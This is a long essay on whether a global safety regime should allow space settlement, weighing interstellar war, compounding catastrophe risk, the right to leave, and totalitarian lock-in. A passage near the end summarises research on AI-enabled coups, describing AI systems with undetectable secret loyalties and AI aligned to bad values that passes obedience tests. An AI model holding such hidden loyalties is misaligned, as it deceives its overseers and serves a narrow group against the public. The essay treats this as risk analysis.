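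Globus and Ruhl make a convincing case for worrying less about asteroids, and their best argument is that an attacker would have better weapons. Globus points out that nuclear weapons are smaller, more accurate and easier to hide, and that enough of them could devastate a planet by causing a nuclear winter. The regime can therefore give asteroids a lower priority, but a settlement able to build and launch a nuclear arsenal should remain one of its main concerns.

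### Why settlers might attack

The philosopher Émile Torres explains how settlers could come to attack people they did not hate in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Deudney's book, then unpublished, inspired Torres's explanation.

A settlement could start to become a threat as its people grow different from those on other worlds. Settlers will adapt to their environments, partly by natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. They will also develop their own languages, religions and governments, until people on different worlds can no longer read each other's intentions. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them.

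People who cannot read each other's intentions have trouble trusting each other. If you buy a knife in case your neighbour attacks, she may think you plan to attack her, and buy a gun. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

On Earth the usual remedy is a common enforcer, which the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan. Torres thinks the distances in space rule one out. Police are useless if they arrive three weeks after a burglary, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, which is 20.4 light years away. A message confirming its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.

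Without an enforcer, threats of retaliation might not be enough to deter attacks. There might be billions of species, and a victim could not be sure which had attacked. A powerful enough weapon might also leave nobody to retaliate. A civilisation that merely suspects its neighbour of planning to attack one day therefore has a reason to attack first.

The philosopher John Danaher restates this as numbered premises in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) and finds they show only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely, because neighbours who share no resources and rarely speak have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what somebody 200 light years away is doing. Torres could answer that this person might be building something that could kill him. But that worry is reasonable only if such a weapon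 is plausible, and some of the weapons in the debate are not.

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković makes this complaint in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to a longer version of Torres's argument. Torres had mentioned weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and that the stars would take tens of millions of years to drift apart. He also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. In his view, delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and delays of years are comparable with those that ancient empires lived with. Some of the effects Torres describes begin to appear only across thousands of light years or more.

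Torres's argument therefore does not fit the ten thousand people on Mars well. They would not become a new species within a few generations, they could exchange messages with Earth the same day, and it would be obvious who had sent a missile from Mars. The security dilemma would still apply to them in full, however. Earth would probably build defences against a settlement it could not inspect, and the settlers would have to guess whether these were purely defensive.

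Ćirković thinks our remote descendants will be more peaceful because they will have left behind the aggression that natural selection gave us. This doesn't answer Torres, whose attacker acts from fear. Any mind that wants to survive, whatever its origin, has some reason to fear a neighbour who could destroy it.

Ćirković's other objection is moral. If diversity leads to war, he argues, it will do so on Earth as well, where people will also redesign themselves and enemies are much closer together. Anyone who accepts Torres's reasoning should therefore suppress differences at home, by force if necessary, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant. He blames the worst crimes of history on attempts to impose uniformity. Torres has a partial answer, which is that Earth, unlike the galaxy, can have a common enforcer, so people there could differ without going to war. Ćirković's objection still counts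 against a regime that keeps people on Earth because they might turn into something strange, but it is much weaker against one that stops them from taking particular weapons with them.

### Whether distance favours the defender

Even a frightened settlement might not attack if it expected to lose. Ćirković calls interstellar warfare an oxymoron. An invader would arrive after decades of travel with only what it had carried, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system that they knew much better. He estimates their advantage at orders of magnitude. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy everything worth taking, and an invader seeking resources could go instead to one of billions of unguarded stars. Strategists use the term "defence dominance" for situations where holding a place takes far fewer resources than conquering or destroying it.

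Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, also argues that settlement would put time and distance back between people, so that a war could not quickly kill everyone. Matthew Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees with Torres that distance would rule out a common peacekeeper but thinks it would also make war difficult and very likely pointless, as it once was between Europe and the Americas. But the Atlantic protected the two sides from each other only until Europeans had ships that could cross it, and the Spanish then conquered the Aztecs. Ćirković makes an exception for cases like this, where one side has vastly better technology, though he thinks such an imbalance is highly unlikely between two groups descended from humans.

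These arguments are mostly about conquest, and a settlement that only wanted to kill would not need to send an army. Suppose settlers at the nearest star fire a one-tonne projectile at Earth at 10 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is equivalent to about 108 megatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. The trip takes 42 years, but light from the launch arrives after 4.2, so anyone watching has about 38 years to prepare. A faster projectile would do more damage and give less warning.

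| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy of one tonne | Warning at a distance of 4.2 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 megatons | 38 years |
| 50% | 3,300 megatons | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 28,000 megatons | 5.6 months |
| 99% | 131,000 megatons | about 15 days |

Roy writes that a space shuttle moving at 10 per cent of light speed would be a "planet killer". At that speed, a shuttle of about 100 tonnes would have a kinetic energy of about 10,800 megatons. That is a little less than the 13,000 megatons Ruhl lists for all nuclear weapons since 1945 combined. It is about one nine-thousandth of the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The shuttle could wreck a civilisation, but a craft would need a mass of over 900,000 tonnes to match the asteroid's energy at the same speed.

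The slower weapons in the table are easier to stop than their energy suggests. Unless the projectile could steer, the attacker would have to aim it to within about one part in six billion to hit Earth. Its speed also makes it vulnerable, because each gram of grit in its path would strike with the energy of about 108 tonnes of TNT. A defender with 38 years to prepare could put a lot of grit in the way. At 99 per cent of light speed, there would be almost no time to prepare, so the defences would have to be in place already.

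Mars is too close to Earth for a weapon like this. Even if the launcher pushed the projectile all the way to Earth when the planets are nearest, the projectile would have to accelerate at over 800 times Earth's gravity to reach a tenth of light speed. The ten thousand would have to use something slower, such as nuclear missiles that took months to arrive. People on Earth would have time to shoot the missiles down if they spotted them, though a missile is much harder to spot than an asteroid.

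Jordan Stone, whose list of galactic dangers appeared in the last section, has changed position on this question. In 2025, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone observed that countries took thousands of years to build and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone expected that, at the limits of technology, attackers would beat any defence. By 2026 Stone thought that basic physics favoured defenders, though it was hard to say by how much. One of Stone's guesses was that a defender would need only about a fifth of the resources used by an attacker with an equally bright star. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a blog post about fully colonised galaxies, reaches the same view, though its author admits to not being a physicist.

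There are good reasons for the change. Clouds of debris around a star would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. An attacker 4.2 light years away also sees the target as it was 4.2 years ago. If the weapon then takes 42 years to arrive, the defenders will have had 46 years to build things the attacker knows nothing about. Whatever survives can start rebuilding at once, and the attacker will not learn for years whether anything survived.

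But Stone's estimate is for swarms of machines that fight over a star's energy and can grow back after losing most of their number. Stone thinks attackers would do much better against human beings, whom radiation can kill over a wide area. Eight billion people live on Earth, and anyone can calculate its position centuries ahead. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes Deudney as expecting expansion to create an "extremely offense dominant" system, but he has in mind worlds a few months apart by ship. Stone and Deudney could both be right, because distance protects people better between stars than between planets, and it protects machines better than people.

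None of this covers attacks that travel at the speed of light. A laser beam or radio message would arrive without warning, because no light from its launch could get here first. Beams weaken over long distances, but messages can be copied perfectly. Ćirković suggests that fanatics would find it easier to send self-reproducing software than soldiers. He uses this to argue that war is unlikely, and expects defences against such software to improve as they have against computer viruses. This would probably be less reassuring to a regime that had banned a dangerous AI, since the settlers could send the AI itself. The regime's best protection would be to control which computers on Earth run what they receive.

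### Why defence dominance also stops the regime

If a settlement cannot conquer Earth, then for the same reasons Earth probably cannot conquer a mature settlement of similar strength. Suppose the ten thousand had gone to another star, where their descendants were tormenting digital minds or testing a weapon that nobody could defend against. The regime would have to send a force that arrived decades later, with old information, to fight people on their home ground. Destroying the settlement might be easier than occupying it, but would also kill any digital minds the force had been sent to save.

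Defence dominance suits a regime that aims only to protect Earth from invasion. But if a regime aims to protect every mind, or to stop the few experiments that could destroy everything, defence dominance may make letting a group go irreversible. An advantage for attackers would not be much better, because the regime could punish a settlement but the settlement could also strike Earth, and each side would have a reason to strike first. The regime can be both safe from a settlement and able to correct it only while the regime is much stronger.

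A new settlement on Mars would be easy to stop at first, because it would have thin walls and few spare parts. A regime with ships nearby could shut it down within hours, but would lose this advantage as the settlement grew.

### How a ban helps the settlers catch up

Suppose, as a second illustration, that a settlement starts with a millionth of Earth's industry. The ten thousand would be about one in 800,000 of the world's people, so this is roughly their share. Earth has banned self-replicating factories and the AI to run them, and grows at 3 per cent a year. The settlers use both and grow at 30 per cent, a rate no country has ever sustained for decades. With continuous growth, the time they need to catch up is the natural logarithm of the starting ratio divided by the difference between the rates:

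ln(1,000,000) ÷ (0.30 − 0.03) ≈ 51 years

In that time Earth's industry grows less than fivefold, while the settlement's grows more than four millionfold. If the settlers managed only 10 per cent growth a year, they would need about 197 years. The difference in growth rates matters much more than the settlement's initial size, since starting ten times smaller would add less than nine years to the 51.

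The settlement's growth rate is the weakest assumption. Settlers have to make their own air before anything else, they may run short of some rare material, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself. But the regime would have banned such factories because it thought somebody could build them, and the ban slows only the people who stay. Ćirković considers a huge imbalance in technology between human groups highly unlikely, but a safety regime that let people leave with forbidden technology would deliberately create one.

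For the first 34 of those 51 years, the settlement would have less than 1 per cent of Earth's industry, and politicians would find it hard to treat such a small place as an emergency. Once it passed 1 per cent, they would have 17 years left. That might be enough if the settlement were on Mars. If it were at the nearest star, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 42 years to get there, arriving about 29 years after the settlement had overtaken Earth.

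The regime could avoid this by dropping its ban as soon as it saw the settlers pulling ahead, which is Deudney's restraint reversal. Earth would then keep up, but everyone there would again live with the danger the regime was founded to prevent.

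## How the risk grows with the number of departures

If an official lets the ten thousand leave for Mars, a second group will soon ask to leave too, and the official will need a reason to refuse. Suppose each settlement has one chance in a million per century of doing something that kills everyone everywhere. Over 100 centuries, one departure then adds a risk of 0.01 per cent, which many people would accept for the sake of ten thousand people's freedom. Each later departure adds almost as much, even the thousandth. An official who judges each application on its own will therefore approve all thousand, creating a total risk of about 9.5 per cent.

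### A single lasting failure

Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a world government would be tempted to ban interstellar settlement for a related reason. He thinks a strong world government is likely in the coming centuries, because human organisations keep growing and few people want less government when they face a big problem. That government may already be limiting economic competition, controlling population growth and keeping people's values from drifting when interstellar settlement becomes an option. An independent colony could drop any of these policies, and if that made it grow faster, it could outcompete everyone who had kept them.

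The government could try to control its colonies instead of banning them, but Hanson thinks this would be very hard. Distant colonists cannot wait years for central approval, and they cannot take part in government as equals without slowing every decision down. The government would also have to succeed with every colony, because if one escapes for good and its descendants spread aggressively, they can undo the government's success with all the others. Hanson says the problem gets worse with more colonies, greater distances and better technology.

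Hanson means a lasting failure, so a rebellion that ended within a generation would not count. Even so, such a failure is probably far more likely than an accident with exotic physics, because it only requires settlers who want to keep expanding, and people willing to cross interstellar space presumably want that more than most. If each colony had a 1 per cent chance per century of breaking away permanently, then with a hundred colonies there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so in the first century.

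Hanson doesn't recommend the ban. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he calls a stable, restrictive world government the biggest long-run obstacle for anyone who wants humanity to spread to the stars. A ban would also have to succeed every time. A reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* replied that people escape even from North Korea, which has the strictest emigration rules of any country, and asked what kind of tyranny could stop every escape forever. A starship is much easier to spot than a person crossing a river at night, so a ban on launches might hold for a long time, but it would have to hold for as long as anyone wanted to leave.

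### How small chances add up

Toby Ord and Jordan Stone apply similar reasoning to the few dangers that spread without limit, such as vacuum decay. In a reply to Stone, Ord points out that 100 billion settled star systems would together face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Ord considers this argument more robust than those about wars in space. Ord had long thought that humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution that would forbid them to attack each other or prepare advanced weapons. But accidents would multiply even if every settlement obeyed it. Ord suspects that getting the risk down to 1 per cent per century might not be that hard. Keeping the total at 1 per cent across 100 billion systems, however, would require each to reduce its own risk to one in ten trillion, and Ord is less sure that this is possible.

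An event with the same small chance of happening in every century will almost certainly happen eventually, and it will happen sooner if more people can cause it. From this, Stone concludes in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that such a danger would doom a galaxy of hundreds of millions of independent star systems relatively quickly.

Suppose there are *N* independent settlements, and each has a chance *p* per century of causing the catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes it in *t* centuries is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *Nt* times. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*Npt*), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

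1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Npt*)

Doubling the number of settlements therefore has the same effect as doubling the time. The table uses the official's figure of one in a million per century.

| Settlements | Risk in 1 century | Risk in 100 centuries | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 69 million years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 69,000 years |
| 1 million | 63% | practically certain | 69 years |
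| 100 billion | practically certain | practically certain | 6 hours |

In the last row, somebody would probably trigger the catastrophe on the first day, although crossing the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to dangerous individuals on a single planet. To estimate how many people might one day be able to build a pathogen that ends civilisation, Sotos counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. In his model, the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of such people and the yearly chance that each will use the pathogen. With 180,000 people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, civilisation would have even odds of lasting 39 years. Sotos also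 calculates that if a constant number of dangerous people would give a median of 600 years, growth of 1 per cent a year in that number would cut the median to less than 200.

Ord would count separately governed settlements rather than their inhabitants. Police in a well-governed star system can stop its most reckless citizen, but a galaxy without a common government is only as safe as its most reckless system. On this view, ten thousand people who leave together under one government count once, while a hundred separately governed groups of a hundred people count a hundred times. This assumes that each settlement polices its members. If the ten thousand all had free use of the DNA synthesisers, Sotos's method of counting each person would fit them better.

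### Reckless settlements and shared risks

Real settlements would not all have the same *p*, and the riskiest would add the most to the total. A thousand settlements, each with a one-in-a-million risk per century, have a combined risk of 0.1 per cent per century. If one more group leaves with a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the total rises to 1.1 per cent. In the extreme case that Sotos mentions, one capable actor is certain to use the technology, so it makes no difference how careful everyone else is.

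This is a serious problem for a policy of free exit, because the people who most want to do what the regime forbids have the strongest reason to leave. It also suggests that a regime could achieve more by refusing the few worst applicants than by halving the number of departures. It might not be able to recognise them, though, because applicants who planned to build something forbidden would be unlikely to disclose it.

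The formula also assumes that settlements fail independently. If they all ran on identical software and always made the same decisions, either all of them would cause the catastrophe or none would, so a million settlements would be no more dangerous than one. According to a reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, something close to this is likely, because humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before it spread between the stars, and a single superintelligent government would then spread with the settlers. Stone answers that the first ship might leave before such a government existed, although a later, faster ship could probably catch up with it.

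Even settlements with nothing else in common share the same laws of physics. The summary *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey that asked 20 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is false. Their answers fell into three groups of about equal size, at 0 to 10 per cent, 50 per cent, and 70 to 95 per cent. The physicists disagree about a fact that is the same everywhere. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, increasing the number of settlements, even to a billion, doesn't make it possible.

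However many settlements there are, the total risk can't exceed the chance that the danger is possible at all. Damon Binder estimated a 25 per cent chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay. Suppose that, if it is possible, each settlement has a four-in-a-million chance of triggering it per century. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk per settlement is one in a million. A million settlements would then have a 24.5 per cent chance of triggering it within a century, compared with 63 per cent if each independently had a one-in-a-million chance. With a thousand settlements, both calculations give about 0.1 per cent. Stone has since estimated a 20 to 70 per cent chance, "depending on the day", that dangers able to destroy a galactic civilisation exist. Even the higher figure leaves a 30 per cent chance that adding settlements creates no such risk.

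The regime could not establish that *p* is low enough by waiting to see what happens. If a thousand settlements survived 100 centuries without a catastrophe, that would be good evidence against any *p* above about three in 100,000, but this limit is still 300 million times the one in ten trillion that Ord's galaxy would need. Even that evidence would be weaker than it looks, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to observe it.

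### Whether the risk falls over time

Stone's near-certainty depends on *p* staying above some minimum. If *p* halves every century, the risk from one settlement over its entire future is twice the risk in its first century, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The total risk from a thousand settlements then never exceeds about 0.2 per cent. For a million settlements it still reaches about 86 per cent, and most of that risk comes in the first century, before *p* has fallen.

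Ord thinks indefinite survival requires humanity to reduce the risk by some constant fraction every century, quite possibly as a deliberate and permanent priority. With independent settlements, the risk would also have to fall with each star system people added. Ord calls this a huge challenge if they add billions of systems within a few centuries.

Settlers spreading between stars could not add new groups that fast. About ten star systems lie within ten light years of Earth, and the number grows roughly with the cube of the distance. Settlers who spread at a tenth of the speed of light would hold about 10 systems after one century, 80 after two and 10,000 after ten. If *p* started at one in a million and halved every century, it would eventually fall faster than the number of systems grew, and the total risk over all time would be about 0.05 per cent. If *p* never fell, the same expansion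 would reach a 50 per cent risk after about 23 centuries.

So a steady decline in risk would be enough, but it's hard to see who would bring it about. By the 23rd century of expansion, each of more than 100,000 systems would have to be about four million times safer than the first ones, with no authority close enough to enforce this. Inside the solar system, people could in principle build a million separate habitats much sooner, but the regime's ships would be months away instead of centuries.

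### Whether one failure reaches everyone

If settlements drift beyond each other's reach, a catastrophe in one cannot harm the others. Two probes do not get out of reach just by flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, because light from one can still catch the other, and so can a bubble of vacuum decay. A commenter in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* hoped that settlements would quickly get out of reach because such probes would separate at nearly twice the speed of light. Another commenter pointed out that if each probe leaves at 0.7 times the speed of light, relativity gives their relative speed as (0.7 + 0.7) ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.94 times the speed of light.

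The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups out of contact with each other, which fast probes can't achieve by themselves. The estimates in the discussion are that this would take about 20 billion years for two such probes, and 100 to 150 billion years for our group of galaxies to lose contact with all the others. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so a regime can't count on expansion to isolate any settlement it is likely to deal with.

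Earlier separation would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. If a million settlements each carry a risk of one in a million per century, and any one of them can destroy all the others, almost certainly nobody survives 100 centuries. If they instead live in a thousand groups of a thousand, and no group can reach another, each group has a 9.5 per cent chance of destroying itself in that time. About 95 groups would do so, and the other 905 would survive.

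Settlers might escape some dangers without going very far. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall doubts Ord's point that a hostile AI would probably strike every settlement, because it could be sent to another world only if someone there received it. Some groups will leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, and a few of those will probably cut off all contact. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

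A critic of Rendall replied that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth wouldn't need a recipient, because a killer probe is far easier to send than a colony. A present-day spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years. Rendall thinks such an attack is improbable, since the attacker would need strange motives and the settlers might see the probe coming. The critic's argument is stronger within the solar system, where settlements would be close together and easier to destroy than Earth. Rendall's hope is more reasonable across interstellar distances, though it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which needs no recipient.

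### Why safety first rises and then falls

Settlements also protect people, because an asteroid or pathogen that kills everyone on one planet leaves people on the others alive. For this reason, Sotos would model each planet as a separate civilisation. He adds that people who had watched another planet's population destroy itself might change their own behaviour.

This protection grows very quickly with the number of planets. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of losing its whole population to a local disaster, and survivors elsewhere can resettle it. With three planets, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is one in a thousand. If humanity kept three planets for the first ten centuries, five until the hundredth, seven until the thousandth and so on, the chance that local disasters would ever kill everyone would be only about 1 per cent. Ord says more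 generally that the number of backups need only grow with the logarithm of time.

Ord combines the protection and the danger in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. With *N* planets, the chance per century of losing everything is roughly 0.1^*N* + *N*/1,000,000, as long as the second term is small.

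| Planets | Local disasters strike all of them | One planet destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 105,000 | practically zero | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Each new planet adds a danger of one in a million, but only a tenth as much protection as the previous one. The second planet reduces the risk from local disasters by nine percentage points. The seventh reduces it by 0.9 in a million, which is less than the danger it adds, so the total risk starts to rise. Humanity would last about 14 million years on average with six planets, compared with about a thousand years on one. With 105,000 planets, it would be no safer than on one. Stone expects the same pattern, because a dispersed population is harder for a single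 disaster to kill but contains more groups that could cause a disaster nobody survives.

Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but changing the numbers has little effect on the best number of planets. If the danger to everyone were a thousand times smaller, the best number would rise only from six to nine. Going above nine would then hardly matter, since even a thousand planets would together have only one chance in a million per century of destroying everyone. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about the difference between a thousand planets and a million, but little reason to stop at exactly six.

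The first settlements would protect humanity less than the model suggests. If a town on Mars had a 90 per cent chance of dying out in any century, adding it would reduce the 10 per cent risk from local disasters only to 9 per cent, instead of to 1. Stone observes that almost none of the disasters people hope to escape would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. But in the discussion of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one commenter points out that a settlement would help even if it couldn't last for ever on its own, as long as it could survive a nuclear winter or a pandemic on Earth and then send people back. A Martian town with several years of spare parts might be able to do that well before it was fully independent.

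That town could do so without leaving the regime. If an asteroid hits Earth, settlers who still accept inspections are as useful as settlers who don't. Dispersal is therefore a strong argument for letting people settle other planets, but a weaker one for releasing them from the ban, except where the disaster is the regime itself becoming harmful. It helps against local disasters if settlements have different weaknesses, so that one flaw does not kill them all, but they all need to be equally careful about the few acts that could kill everyone. The two aims are compatible on Mars, where inspectors can visit, but much harder to combine at another star.

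A regime could also use the formula to limit departures. To keep the total risk over 100 centuries below about 1 per cent, it could allow 0.01 ÷ (100 × *p*) of them. That means one departure if *p* is one in 10,000 per century, a hundred if it is one in a million, and 100,000 if it is one in a billion. Nobody knows which of these is closest. If the regime set the limit at a hundred, the 101st group would have to stay on Earth because it had applied too late, even if it was as careful as the others.

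## What forbidding departure costs in liberty and lock-in

An official who turns away the 101st group has to tell people who have harmed nobody that they can never leave. Many political philosophers would say this violates a basic right. Forbidding departure also means that if the regime later turns bad, nobody will be living outside it.

### The right to leave

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made departure central to his ideal society in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine that anyone could create a world with whatever inhabitants and rules they liked, and that each inhabitant could leave and create another. People would soon abandon a tyrant's world, and the worlds that lasted would be those whose members could imagine no other lasting world they would prefer. Nozick thought the closest real equivalent would be many different communities under a minimal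 common framework. A community could be communist or strictly religious if its members accepted that and remained free to leave.

*The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the title as a metaphor in which society is the sea and its associations are small islands. The members of each island set its rules and can enforce them on one another, and anyone who won't comply has to leave. Norton points out that freedom of association is useful even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they may never have chosen.

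Neither Nozick nor Kukathas quite supports the ten thousand who want to go to Mars, though the group could quote both. The two philosophers defend leaving a community for somewhere else in a wider order, whereas the ten thousand want to leave the wider order itself. Nozick's framework even includes a central authority to stop communities from attacking each other and to protect each person's right to leave. A regime that only prevented mass death would look a lot like part of that framework.

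Ilya Somin, a law professor, makes an argument that fits their case better. He supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, but in a Cato Institute essay he opposes world government because nobody could escape it. He thinks people have more control when they "vote with their feet" by emigrating than when they vote in elections. A single ballot almost never changes the result, so most voters sensibly pay little attention to politics. Someone choosing a country will live with that choice, so they have good reason to study it first. Governments also compete for workers and investment, and copy each other's successes. Somin doubts that a world government would make it easier to move between regions, since many governments restrict movement inside their own borders.

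Most of this doesn't apply to a regime that bans a few weapons and leaves everything else to states. People could still move to a country with lower taxes or better schools. Somin would answer that the regime's limits probably wouldn't last. The central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises, and a regime founded to prevent catastrophes would almost always be facing one. He adds that a world state that doesn't call itself one may be more dangerous than one that does, because fewer people will notice it in time to object.

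Somin also thinks the major powers can solve global problems by agreement, and cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced damage to the ozone layer. That approach works when each country adds a little to the problem, as with the ozone layer, which can recover even if a few small countries keep polluting. It would not work against the pathogen, because a single laboratory could release it.

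### When danger to others limits the right

Hardly anyone thinks the right to leave is absolute. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but it lets states restrict that right by law where necessary to protect national security, public health or the rights of others, among other things.

Libertarians allow some exceptions, but fewer. Kukathas (2001), in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, imagines a society whose first rule forbids aggression, which includes initiating physical violence or the threat of it. Settlers who pointed missiles at Earth and demanded money would clearly be aggressors, but ten thousand people with DNA synthesisers have not threatened anybody and only expose others to a risk.

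Nozick argued that other people may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. But they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, since he might never have hurt anyone. By the same reasoning, the regime could forbid the ten thousand to leave but would owe them substantial compensation, and it is hard to say what would make up for losing a planet.

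The regime could also let the settlers leave without their synthesisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right of a group to run its own affairs as two different rights, so an official might respect the first and limit the second in this way. But the settlers need those machines to make medicine and seed, and would probably die without them. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat criticise Kukathas on this point, arguing that people need the real capability to leave as well as freedom from interference. To give the settlers that capability, a regime that kept the synthesisers would have to supply the medicine itself, or find a machine that could make medicine but not the pathogen.

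So the right to leave should give way only when the danger is grave and the regime has no milder way to prevent it. A strict quarantine on Earth would probably deal with a leaked pathogen, so the case for keeping these settlers at home is fairly weak. No quarantine would stop a bubble of vacuum decay. If a group could trigger one, everyone else's right to live would have to come before its members' freedom to go.

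### How a bad world order could last

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether totalitarian governments are short-lived by nature or have only been unlucky. In a book chapter he quoted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst of them did not last long. Hitler's government ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

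In two of these cases, the terror eased because the dictator died and his successors were less committed to it. A regime that wants to last must therefore make sure its future leaders are true believers, most obviously by shielding them from foreign ideas. But a state that cuts off its elite in this way will fall dangerously behind its rivals, a problem Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind or be defeated by. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, such as genetic testing. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he writes that political views are partly inherited, so a regime could use tests to protect itself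 from sceptics.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. When he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk, but warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for creating such a government.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours calls permanent totalitarian rule "a tall order", because the regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then get rid of outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These obstacles are less reassuring under a global safety regime than they are today, because such a regime would already have overcome some of them by covering the whole planet and watching everyone on it. Caplan's 5 per cent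 estimate averages over futures with and without a world government, so the figure should be higher for a world that already had one.

Somin guesses that even with a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50 per cent, and that ordinary dictatorship is more likely. To show how a small risk builds up, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He gives the risk over a century as 37 per cent, but it is 63 per cent. The 37 per cent is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99 to the power of 100).

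Advanced AI could remove the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, two critics of the bleaker forecasts about space, wrote *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) with the physicist Jess Riedel. The paper concludes that AI able to do all human work could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and that institutions built on such AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

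In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains how values might be locked in. Values change over time partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written instructions don't prevent this, because books get lost and always leave something out. An AI does not have to age, and its operators can copy it and use error correction to keep the copies identical. If its goals drift anyway, they can restore an earlier version. Assadi also mentions life extension, because a ruler who never aged would have much the same effect.

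More recent work describes how a small group might gain that much power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes three dangers that other researchers identified in a study of AI-enabled coups. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader instead of an institution, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people might keep the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons to themselves. In the past, plotters needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refused. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to AI-enabled totalitarianism, adds better surveillance and AI that its makers have successfully aligned to bad values. Tests of whether the AI obeys its makers would not detect that last problem, because nothing has malfunctioned.

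MacAskill also thinks that a company or country that controls the first superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. The ten thousand could then be living under a global regime that nobody had designed or voted for.

### Why the hedge has to come early

Besides being a refuge, a free settlement could encourage resistance to a tyranny on Earth. Somin argues that the West's example played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

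But people would have to leave before they needed to, while they still had a decent government that might let them go. A government bad enough to flee would be the least likely to allow it. An official who waits for clear signs of tyranny to let people leave will probably be too late, and may no longer have the authority to decide.

The settlement must also be able to survive without Earth's help and resist Earth's ships by the time the regime turns bad. The very fast-growing settlement imagined earlier needed 51 years to match Earth's industry. If Earth had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which is Somin's illustrative rate, the chance of it happening within those 51 years would be 40 per cent. A settlement that obeyed the ban on self-replicating factories would take much longer to escape Earth's control, if it ever did.

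A deeper problem with using exit as a hedge is that it can't provide much protection against a tyrannical Earth without creating some danger. The distance, weapons or industry that help a settlement defy a tyrannical government also help it defy a decent one, and make it harder to stop if its own people do something terrible.

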